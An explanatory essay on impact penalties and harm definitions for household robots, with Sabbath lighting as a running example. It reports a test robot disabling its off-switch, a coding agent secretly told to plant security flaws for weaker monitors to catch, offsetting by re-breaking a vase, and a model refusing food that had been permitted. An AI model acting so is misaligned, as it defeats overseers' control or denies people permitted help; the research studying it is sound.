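Here s is the state of the home, a is the robot's action, r is the task reward, s′ is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far s′ has moved from b. The weight β works like the weight in the rug example, so a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs. Unlike the count of dirty squares, d can be defined without anyone having thought of rugs.

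### What the robot compares the home with

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the home as it was when the robot began. But homes also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out that this baseline can penalise a robot even for the movement of a clock's hands. A robot can also raise its score by preventing changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot could reach its goal just as fast whether or not it touched the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot took the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of change they tried, because the restaurant would change permanently if the customer ate it.

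The inaction baseline is the home as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The sushi is no longer a problem, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can cause problems when the robot's task is to prevent something. In another simulation, a belt carries a vase towards the edge, and the robot earns its reward by lifting the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

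Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to keep a robot from undoing its own work to reduce its penalty. After each action, the robot compares the home with how it would be if the robot had skipped only that action. The robot is penalized for each change once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. Some damage takes time to appear, so the robot also has to simulate what would happen in both cases if it then did nothing more.

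| Baseline | What the robot compares the home with | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The home when the robot began | The robot blocks changes that people make |
| Inaction | The home if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The home if the robot had skipped its latest action | Damage is free if skipping the action would also cause it |

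Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a machine driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee spills anyway, so spilling the coffee while driving adds no penalty. Similarly, a humanoid carrying soup might drop it if its motors stopped, in which case a spill would add no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that baselines in which the machine does nothing are still common.

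### Counting what can no longer happen

The simplest measure of change depends only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which counts how many possible states of the home the robot has put out of reach:

d(s′; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; z) − R(s′; z), 0)

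The sum runs over every possible state z, and n is the number of states. R(x; z) is the reachability of z from x. If the quickest route takes N steps, R is γ to the power N. The discount γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make distant states count for less. If no route exists, R is 0. The penalty uses the larger of the difference and 0, so only losses count. In the undiscounted version γ is 1, so R is 1 for every state the robot can reach from x.

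Suppose a home has only four states, because the hall light is on or off and some spoiled food is in the fridge or gone. The robot can switch the light either way, but it can't bring back food it has thrown out. At the start, the light is off and the food is in the fridge, so the robot can reach all four states.

| State of the home | Reachable after switching the light on? | Reachable after discarding the food? |
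|---|---|---|
| Light off, food there | yes | no |
| Light on, food there | yes | no |
| Light off, food gone | yes | yes |
| Light on, food gone | yes | yes |
| Penalty (share of states lost) | 0 | 0.5 |

Discounting changes the penalties but can't make the light's larger than the food's, because the food's is always 1/(1 − γ) times the light's. With γ at 0.9, the light's penalty is 0.0475, because switching it off again takes a step, and the food's is 0.475. Changing β can't reverse the order either, because β multiplies both penalties.

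Many families would find this ranking odd, since nobody wants rotten food back. A household that keeps the Sabbath may reverse it. If the machine switches on the hall light on a Friday night because somebody has walked past, the family may regard that as a serious breach of the Sabbath, and they may be glad that the food is gone.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner and colleagues measure change differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises actions that alter how well it could pursue them:

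R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, λ is the weight, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could earn for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal, with later rewards discounted. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by Scale stops the penalty from depending on how large the goals' rewards are.

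The goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, including ones nobody has thought of, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue some arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to do what people want. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each built around one side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling the robot's off-switch. In all five, the full method completed the task or behaved as desired without causing the side effect. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the off-switch, and the original form of relative reachability failed in two of the five worlds. The robot had 30 random goals by default, but five could be enough.

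The method also penalises gains in ability. A robot that hides so nobody can turn it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested the method in much larger simulated worlds, where preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

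These results are impressive for a method with no information about what anyone values. But switching on the hall light still gets a small penalty, even with a goal written specially for it. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, one that earns a point for each step with the light off and another that earns a point for each step with the food still there. With a discount of 0.9, doing nothing is worth 10 points on each goal, so Scale is 20. Switching the light on loses only one point, because the robot could switch it off again straight away, so the penalty is 1/20, or 0.05. Discarding the food loses all 10 points on its goal, for a penalty of 0.5. But for the family, switching the light off again wouldn't undo having turned it on during the Sabbath.

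### Adding time and cause

An engineer might reply that the four-state home leaves out what matters. The family cares when the light came on and what caused it, so the state should include both.

The engineer needs to add a permanent record of whether a resident has ever set off the light on the Sabbath. The home then has eight states. Once the record changes to "yes", it can never change back, so four of the eight become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. Adding only the day of the week would not help, because the robot can still switch the light off on a Friday. Adding the full date would make things worse under the starting-state baseline, because every earlier moment becomes unreachable and the penalty grows even while the robot stands still.

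That is an improvement, but discarding the food also makes four of the eight states unreachable, so the two now get the same penalty. Changing any yes-or-no fact that can change only once also gets a penalty of 0.5, if the fact is independent of everything else in the model. A record of whether the robot had ever entered the pantry would count as much as the Sabbath. After the first breach is recorded, later breaches add no penalty.

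Krakovna and colleagues suggest remedying this by giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people. With suitable weights, the formula could rank the light above the food. But somebody would then have chosen what to record and how much each record matters, and those choices amount to the list of values that impact measures were meant to avoid.

Also, only someone who already knows the rule would think to distinguish actions triggered by a timer from those triggered by a footstep. General Electric made a similar distinction for its refrigerators, and a large language model trained on rabbis' rulings could probably do so too. But neither could determine from the rulings whether the people in a particular flat keep the Sabbath, or which rabbi's ruling on walking past sensors they follow.

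### Which problems researchers have solved

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, list several difficulties unrelated to religion, one of which is that doing nothing isn't always safe. They think inaction would usually be safe for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a system driving a car on a motorway, and they call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Researchers still tend to assume that inaction is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which offers safety proofs for a different kind of AI system, assumes that withholding a prediction leads to inaction and that inaction is the cautious choice. It calls for a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky.

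Offsetting is also harder to handle than the vase on the belt suggests, because people sometimes want it. Lindner and colleagues borrow an example from a later paper by Krakovna's team, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). A robot opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so it should undo its own change by shutting the door. Under stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it shuts the door. Krakovna's team defines side effects by their influence on tasks that someone may want done later, and suggests that people's feedback could help decide which tasks those are.

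A robot that predicts consequences in great detail may stop acting. If each step it takes alters thousands of small things, every action carries a large penalty, and the robot scores best by standing still. Lowering the penalty's weight gets it moving again but may also allow real damage.

Impact measures also treat good and bad changes alike unless someone supplies values. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant is penalised by the mass of its waste, which may favour a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen. In a home, a penalty on the amount of cleaning fluid used could favour a small dose of something toxic over a bucket of soapy water. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current measures need somebody to specify the value of an impact, and that nobody has settled how.

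The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does its job. Suppose a robot does nothing at weights above 2.4 and breaks things at weights below 2.1. A designer who starts at 5 and goes down in steps of 0.5 will move from 2.5, where the robot does nothing, to 2.0, where it breaks things, and will skip the settings that work.

Relative reachability in its exact form requires comparing every pair of states, which is infeasible in a real kitchen. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes from earlier work that a machine can instead learn which actions are irreversible from the order in which it observes events. For example, it can learn that breaking a plate is irreversible because it sees whole plates break but never sees broken ones become whole.

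The largest advance concerns the weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility preservation so that the machine adjusts the weight as it works. They replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, including ratings from other AI models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each action, the weight changes as follows:

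new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how badly the action turned out, from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If a family accepts complaints after one run in 20, α is 0.05. With η at 0.1, each complaint raises the weight by 0.095 and each run without one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 runs without a complaint to offset one complaint.

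Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software repairs. They secretly told a coding agent to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions, and had weaker models score its work. Without the penalty, flawed code went through in 55% of cases. With the penalty and a target of 10%, the rate was 9.7%. In a text adventure game, the rate of ethical violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 6.2% with the penalty and a target of 5%.

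They also proved that the average loss can exceed α by at most ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) divided by the number of runs, where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the robot always chooses its default action. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 2, the family's margin above α is 21 divided by the number of runs. The proof therefore allows complaints after as many as 26% of the first 100 runs and about 7% of the first 1,000. This is a worst case, and the experiments did much better.

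The method largely solves the problem of choosing λ if the default action is harmless and something reports the losses. In a home, the residents would have to report them, so the maker would no longer set the weight centrally. Overman and Bayati say the method suits frequent, minor violations better than very rare catastrophes. Changing the weight also can't change which of two actions has the larger penalty. To rank the light above the food, somebody would have to add a score for the Sabbath, just as the researchers chose scores for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust in their game.

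### From change to harm

Perhaps the penalty should apply to harm, which is what people object to, rather than to change. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it, and a good definition might apply in every home.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

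h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The machine took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. An outcome that the default action ā might have produced is y*, and P is the probability that ā would have produced it, given everything that did happen. U measures how good a result is for the person, and the sum runs over all possible y*. A machine that avoids harm maximises U − λh.

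"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. A machine that only counted survivors would rate the two equally, but doctors prefer the first, which never kills anyone who would have lived. Measured against no treatment, the first treatment's harm is 0 and the second's is 10%, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated.

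This fits the hall light better than an impact measure does, because it lets people object to how something came about as well as to the result. Richens and colleagues prove that scoring only circumstances, actions and outcomes can't reliably capture such preferences. Under mild assumptions, conditions can change so that a machine using any such score chooses needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. A score that records only whether the light is on will fail for a similar reason if a family objects to the light because a resident set it off.

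Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, developed a rival definition with two colleagues. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An action does harm if it leaves someone below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, then give the amount:

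harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the utility of what happened, u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome, and d is the default.

The two definitions can give different results for the robot that chips a cup while clearing the table. Each chipped cup counts as −1. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the harm is 1 if the default action is to leave the table alone, and 0 if the default is the clumsy teenager, who would have chipped two cups. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a family that expects no chipped cups has a d of 0, so the harm is 1 even if the teenager was about to take over. They wouldn't call that case "strict harm", though, because the teenager would have done worse. If the family takes two chipped cups for granted, d is −2 and the harm is 0.

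Each side has found counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that, under the formula Richens and colleagues propose, a default action can never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, but the formula gives a harm of 0 if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default for that question is giving no treatment. The choice of default matters for household robots because a maker might propose its factory routine as the default, and a robot that kept to the routine could then never harm anyone, by definition. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition counts too much as harm. In the treatment example, it attributes a harm of 16% to the treatment that never kills, because some patients who die after it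 would have survived with the other one.

### Where custom comes back in

Both definitions are general enough that a maker could install either in every robot it sells, but neither includes a rule for choosing the default action. Richens and colleagues write that no single default action suits all situations. If a doctor and a bystander both fail to treat a patient, they do the same thing, but the doctor had a duty to act.

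Beckers and colleagues show how harm can depend on custom with the example of a diner who decides not to tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the diner has done no harm. The diner's action, its consequences and the value of the money can all be the same in both restaurants, and only the default, which comes from custom, differs. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows where people disagree.

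The choice of default determines whether the Colemans, an Orthodox Jewish couple in Bournemouth, were harmed when their hallway lights began to respond to movement. The couple could use the old lights, which stayed on all the time, as the default, and by that comparison they were plainly worse off. The company that ran the building could use an ordinary modern hallway, and by that comparison it had only declined to do them a favour. Both sides could agree on every fact about the wiring and use the same formula, and still disagree about whether the change did harm.

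Some researchers avoid the difficulty by leaving harm undefined. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has the designer name a harmful event and proves results about the probability of that event. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision, which someone also has to supply. These choices are reasonable for a mathematical paper, but a maker of household AI that copied them would still have to decide which events count as harmful for a family it had never met.

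### Rules that travel well

There is still a narrower case for central specification. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) observes that nearly all human cultures have held some version of the idea that people should, where reasonable, avoid harming others. It lists three senses of harm common in law and philosophy: something gets damaged or broken, someone suffers an injustice, or someone's interests suffer a setback. Customs affect what counts as an injustice much more than they affect whether a burn hurts.

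A maker can therefore write rules against injury and fire once. No family has to teach a robot not to grip a child's throat or to keep the gas off when nothing is cooking. These rules hold even in homes that keep the Sabbath, since Jewish law sets Sabbath restrictions aside to save a life. Such rules work better as fixed limits than as penalties, because a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Krakovna and colleagues reject fixed limits as a general answer to side effects, but they accept that limits work well when designers know exactly what the machine must avoid. Designers mostly know this about fire. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise expect makers to correct safety-critical effects by redesigning the model and testing it thoroughly before returning the machine to service.

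Irreversible loss is a good candidate for a general penalty. If a robot threw out the piece of broken toy from a family's bowl of odds and ends, relative reachability would penalise the loss without any information about toys. Too much caution also does less harm than too little, because someone can still throw away rubbish the robot kept but can't get back a toy it threw out. Letting a recording leave the house is also irreversible, since strangers who see it can't be made to forget it, but to penalise this the robot's model would have to include who has seen what.

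These rules can conflict. If a robot keeps spoiled food because throwing it out can't be undone, a resident who has lost their sense of smell may eat it and get sick. The injury rule should take priority in that case, and a maker could set that priority in advance for every home.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high value of a general penalty as a signal that the machine should ask a person before it acts. This would protect the contents of the bowl but wouldn't help the family with the hallway light, because the penalty for switching the light on is zero. A robot that asked only about large penalties would check with the family before throwing out rotten food, but not before switching on the light.

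## Can a machine learn a household's penalties without first doing the harm?

A family that keeps the Sabbath could tell its machine to leave the hall light alone on Friday nights. This is an example of local learning, in which a machine infers or adjusts its penalties in the home from instructions, corrections, questions or observation. Local learning can pick up rules that no maker thought of, but it often comes too late. If a robot raises a penalty's weight only after a complaint, somebody has to suffer the loss before the robot becomes more careful. That is a fair way to teach it about crumbs but a poor way to teach it about an heirloom or the Sabbath, because the family can't undo the first mistake.

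### Approvals and corrections

One way to avoid that first mistake is to collect feedback during a training period. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot chooses among several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot then treats as unacceptable | Can it come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes or no to an action the robot proposes | Any action that got a no | Yes |
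| Correction | Watches the robot and steps in with a better action | Every other action in that situation | Only if the person is quick |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action | Yes |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe way to act | The robot's own plan, wherever it differs | Yes |

Some of these conclusions are unwarranted. When a person ranks two safe actions, they still have to pick one, and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. Similarly, if a father happens to walk round the left side of the table during a demonstration, the robot infers that going round the right side does harm.

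The robot starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects. It sorts situations into groups by their features, such as a vase on carpet, a vase on a bare floor and no vase at all. It then asks most often about the groups where its earlier predictions proved most wrong. To decide which kind of feedback to request, it scores each format f:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

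Here ψ is the chance that the person will answer in that format, and C is the effort it takes them. V measures how far the robot's predictions still differed from the person's feedback after it last used the format. The second part favours formats the robot has rarely tried. In it, t is the number of the current round, n is the number of answers so far in that format, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

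Suppose a resident answers 90% of requests for approval, at an effort of 1, and 60% of requests for correction, at an effort of 3. If the remaining gaps are 0.6 for approvals and 0.1 for corrections, the first part of the score is 1.5 for approvals and 2 for corrections, so the robot asks for a correction unless it has used corrections much more often than approvals. After each round, it retrains a model that predicts whether an action will have no side effect, a mild one or a severe one, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

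Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated worlds, where it kept side effects at or below the level of rival ways of choosing questions. Among single formats, corrections prevented side effects with the least feedback, but they require somebody to watch the robot the whole time. The learned caution also slowed the robot. In a world with vases that it couldn't entirely avoid, it needed about 63 moves to reach its goal. A robot that ignored side effects needed 36, and one that had the true penalties from the start needed 54.

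A computer generated the feedback in three of the worlds, and recordings of people playing an arcade game supplied it in the fourth. The method also assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate. In a home that keeps the Sabbath, pressing a button or giving a voice command to object to the hall light coming on could be a further breach, so a resident may have to wait until Saturday night, by which time the light may have come on a dozen times.

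The robot also needs to record the facts that matter to the household. In the vase world, it predicts harm from only two facts, whether there is a vase and whether there is carpet. A robot that didn't record the day of the week couldn't reconcile a household's yes to the hall light on Thursday with its no on Friday.

### Learning from 40 remarks

Few people would want to approve every action a general-purpose robot might take, so the robot has to generalise from limited feedback. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, Patel and Chernova (2024) interviewed five people aged 65 to 85, asking each about 74 to 85 household tasks. For each task, the person said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or leave it alone.

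The five people agreed only a little more than chance would predict, with an average pairwise score of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because it would follow the recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it personally. They also couldn't easily have written their preferences down in advance, because they would have needed an average of 76.5 separate rules for every 100 situations.

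Patel and Chernova therefore looked for the reasons behind the preferences. They had GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, score each part of a task from 1 to 10 on concepts such as fragility or how mundane the task is. A much smaller model then learned from one person's remarks which concepts mattered to that person. If someone refuses help with pasta because they are particular about food, the robot can guess that it shouldn't cook an omelette for them either.

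After 40 remarks, the system predicted the right response to a new task 71% of the time, compared with roughly 61% for GPT-4 given the same remarks and 46% for a system of if-then rules. Its accuracy fell to 64% when the researchers left people's explanations out of the training. Its mistakes tended to be cautious. In 9% of cases it would have done something the person wanted it to leave alone, and most of its other mistakes were tasks it skipped.

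Much of the error came from GPT-4's common-sense judgements, such as that a pot involves an open flame. When the researchers replaced its scores with the person's own where available, accuracy rose to 89%. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they couldn't determine whether a given person counts mixing batter as the kind of cooking they are particular about.

Another of the failures might remain even with a better model. One participant objected to a robot handling their pet, but the system missed this because the remarks it had learned from didn't cover grooming an animal. Generalising works when a new case resembles something the person has already mentioned. If a family has talked only about cooking and laundry, the robot has little basis for inferring a rule about lights.

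### Preferences in the state of a room

A home may hold evidence of rules that nobody has mentioned. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed using this evidence in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" (2019). People have usually been acting in a home for a long time before a robot arrives, so its state partly reflects what they want. Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in a room that somebody regularly walks through. A person who didn't care about the vase might have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that it should go round the vase. It does this by estimating how likely people with different preferences would have been to leave the room in this state.

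A white rug between the front door and the kitchen shows how this could work. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the family minds shoes on the rug. If families who mind have a clean rug 90% of the time and families who don't have one 5% of the time, then finding it clean raises the chance that this family minds to about 95%:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The robot can work out the household's penalties before it acts. It learns almost nothing from a clean rug in a spare bedroom that nobody enters, because that rug would be clean whether or not the household cared about keeping it clean.

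The inference goes wrong when people leave things in place out of inertia. A machine that treated the old stacks of magazines in one Lausanne living room as something the owner wanted to keep would have protected them, although the owner was glad to clear them away. The same reasoning would correctly protect a family's bowl of odds and ends.

A dark hallway looks the same on Thursday and Friday, so its state doesn't reveal a rule about the Sabbath. A timer in a socket or a strip of tape over a motion sensor might be evidence of one, although people also cover sensors to sleep. The robot also has to look for such clues, and some families would rather put up with a dirty rug than have a camera examine their shelves for signs of their religion.

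### Changing the room instead of the robot

A resident who knows about a side effect can sometimes prevent it without teaching the machine anything. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, turned this into a procedure. The robot plans its task and shows the resident some sample routes. The resident estimates how much harm they would do, and changes the room if the amount is above a tolerance threshold. Among the possible changes, the resident picks the one with the highest value:

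value of a change = reduction in the side-effect penalty − cost of the change

The robot then plans again in the altered room. The cycle stops when the penalty is within the threshold, when the resident has tried every option, or when no change is worth making. The method also limits how much longer the robot's task may take, and undoes any change that exceeds the limit.

Suppose the robot's route soils four squares of rug and each counts as one unit of penalty. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiments, the deduction is 0.2 units per square for a protective sheet and 0.4 for removing the rug. The sheet is worth 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 and removal 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, so a resident with a threshold of 3 lays down a sheet. A resident with a threshold of 5 does nothing, even though the sheet is worth the same to them.

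In principle, the resident can spot the problem on a map before the robot moves. In the simulations, five or fewer sample routes were enough to find a change to the room that prevented the damage completely. A robot that learned from feedback only which specific actions to avoid did no better than one that learned nothing, because it replaced each action with another that could be just as bad. Generalising from the feedback helped. But the main test allowed the robot no extra time, and a robot that would have needed longer to follow the feedback ignored it altogether, which biased the comparison towards changing the room.

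Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people in a survey whether they would do this work. They recruited 500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and invited 300 who were over 30 to answer questions about a household robot. They kept 180 valid answers. In one example, the robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor.

| Question about the household robot | Result |
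|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 |
| Trust in the robot's abilities unaffected | 52.22% |
| Trust might suffer if the side effect continued | 34.44% |
| Would put down a protective sheet | 74.45% |
| Would pay $10 for the sheet, among those willing to use one | 64.39% |

People's answers varied widely around the average. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.35, close to the roughly 1.41 expected if everyone had picked a number from 1 to 5 at random. If a maker set every robot's tolerance to 3, that number would describe few of these people well.

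The answers also cover only one mild effect, and tolerance can differ between effects. When the same researchers asked about self-driving cars, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. Respondents also only imagined the wet wall, and the survey didn't ask who would dry it. Someone who expects a cleaner to dry it may report a high tolerance.

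Changing the room can protect things the robot can't detect. A sheet, for example, keeps a rug clean whether or not the robot's model includes rugs. Such changes can even help with religious rules, as when the Colemans taped over the sensors in their hallway. But somebody has to think of each change and keep making it, and the robot will dirty the rug the first time they forget the sheet.

### Starting from a guess about culture

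A robot could also arrive with a guess about the person and correct it through conversation. CARESSES, a European and Japanese project, built such a system for older people. According to *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017), the designers wanted to use a person's national culture "as a hint" about their identity while allowing for individual differences. They recognised that the system might store sensitive information about the person's family.

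*Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes how the system stores its knowledge in three layers. The first contains topics from all the cultures it covers, so an English user can still talk about things that are more common in Japan. The second contains estimates of how likely someone from a particular culture is to like each topic. The designers set these estimates with help from experts in transcultural nursing. The third records what this person has said, which replaces the estimates as the robot learns.

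The robot might therefore start by asking a woman who describes herself as English about tea rather than coffee. In a sample dialogue it says, "I know that many English persons love tea. Do you?" If she prefers coffee, she says so and the robot updates its record, so a wrong first guess takes a few seconds of her time.

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve had a robot with knowledge of their culture, 11 had one with generic knowledge, and ten had no robot. Those with robots could use them for up to 18 hours over two weeks, and both versions adapted to the individual in the second week.

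| Group | Emotional wellbeing before and after (0 to 100) | Robot's perceived cultural competence after one and two weeks (0 to 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural knowledge | 83.0, 89.3 | 20.8, 22.4 |
| Robot with generic knowledge | 74.2, 74.9 | 19.5, 21.3 |
| No robot | 82.8, 67.6 | none |

Emotional wellbeing held up significantly better with the culturally tailored robot than with no robot, and loneliness did not change significantly. But the trial didn't establish that cultural knowledge caused this benefit. The tailored robot's advantage over the generic one was close to significant on two measures of mental health, but the groups were very small. Residents' ratings of cultural competence rose slightly more for the generic robot. Both robots were learning about each resident by then, although Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that residents may also have become better at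 using them.

The trial measured wellbeing rather than side effects, and the robot stayed in one spot for safety, but one of its topics could still have caused harm. The designers expected English residents to enjoy subjects such as football, Hollywood films and World War 2. A resident aged 84 at the time of the trial had been a child during the war. Some people of that age like to talk about the war, but others lost a parent in it. The robot can drop the subject once a resident objects, but if the memory is painful, asking about it has already caused harm.

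Surveys could supply better starting guesses about conduct in the home. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China what a home robot should do in various situations. If an emergency arose while the owner was in the bathroom, the Americans preferred a robot that entered without knocking, rating this 5.35 out of 7 against 4.32 for knocking first. The Chinese respondents slightly preferred knocking, by 4.79 to 4.56.

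Country explained about 4% of the variation in how people rated barging in. The kind of emergency explained about 10%, since people were more willing to accept it during a fire than after a pipe burst. A robot could use these averages to make a reasonable first guess, but knowing the kind of emergency would help it more than knowing the owner's country of origin.

### When is a question worth asking?

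The tea question is cheap, and the robot could ask one like it before each new action. Residents would soon tire of this, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. A simple one compares the expected harm of acting without permission with the cost of a question:

ask if p × H > c

The robot asks before acting if pH > c, where p is the chance that somebody in the home would object, H is the harm if they do, and c is the burden of asking. This rule assumes that someone is there to answer and that the answer prevents the harm. Suppose the harm is 100 and the burden of asking is 1. If the chance of an objection is 2%, the expected harm is 2, so the robot asks. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is 0.5, so it acts without asking.

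Until the robot has information about the home, it has to use the maker's estimate of p. Suppose the maker sells 1,000 hallway lights in a country where five buyers would strongly object to a light that comes on when they walk past on Friday night. The estimate is 0.5%, and none of the lights asks. In a country where 20 of the 1,000 buyers would object, the estimate is 2%, and every light asks. The same family would be asked in one country but not in the other. If the maker has never heard of the Sabbath, its estimate is effectively zero and no family is asked anywhere.

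Central assumptions therefore determine which rules a machine can learn by asking. The maker's estimate of H matters just as much. An engineer who considers an unwanted light trivial might set H at 1, and then the machine wouldn't ask even if half of its owners objected.

The calculation changes when the machine repeats the action. Asking all 1,000 homes once carries a total penalty of 1,000 points, while one Friday without asking does 500 points of harm across the five families. After two Fridays without a complaint, the harm equals the penalty for asking, and within a year it reaches 26,000 points. A better rule would multiply the expected harm by the number of times the machine is likely to repeat the action before somebody corrects it. That number is largest in homes where people don't complain, perhaps because they don't know they can change the setting, so those homes benefit most from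 being asked.

Observation can help the machine decide where to ask. Suppose 40% of the families who object have tape over a sensor somewhere, compared with 2% of other families. If the machine finds tape, it should raise its estimate that the family objects from 0.5% to about 9%. That is far too low to conclude that the family keeps the Sabbath, but more than enough to justify asking.

The burden of answering questions also varies. A question is more disruptive at three in the morning than at breakfast, and on the Sabbath a family may be unable to answer a machine at all, so it should ask before Friday evening. A question about religion may feel intrusive, as the one about the war might. A machine could instead ask during setup whether there are times when it should leave lights and appliances alone. That question covers the Sabbath, a night worker's sleep and a baby's nap without requiring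 anyone to explain why.

### Following rules that someone has stated

Once a family has answered, the machine still has to apply the rule correctly. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests this by using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to control a simulated household robot. The model receives a panoramic view from the robot's head and what the residents say, then issues commands such as picking something up or handing it over. Another AI model controls how the residents react.

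The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in six simulated weeks of household life, and another 210 that provide background. A resident may mention a favourite drink on Tuesday and expect the robot to remember it on Thursday. Where possible, scores are based on what happened, such as who is holding the bowl at the end. An AI judge assesses conversations, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled items.

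One of the six weeks follows a Korean family celebrating Seollal, the Lunar New Year. The robot receives the household's rules in advance, including that elders eat before children and that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam. The best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, passed 87% of the 100 episodes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 37%.

In one episode, Emma wants something filling before an afternoon exam. The robot has to avoid the soup and bring her rice cakes from the ceremony table, which Grandma has said everyone may now share. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, avoided the soup but told Emma that the ceremony food was off limits. It applied a restriction that Grandma had already lifted, so Emma went without lunch.

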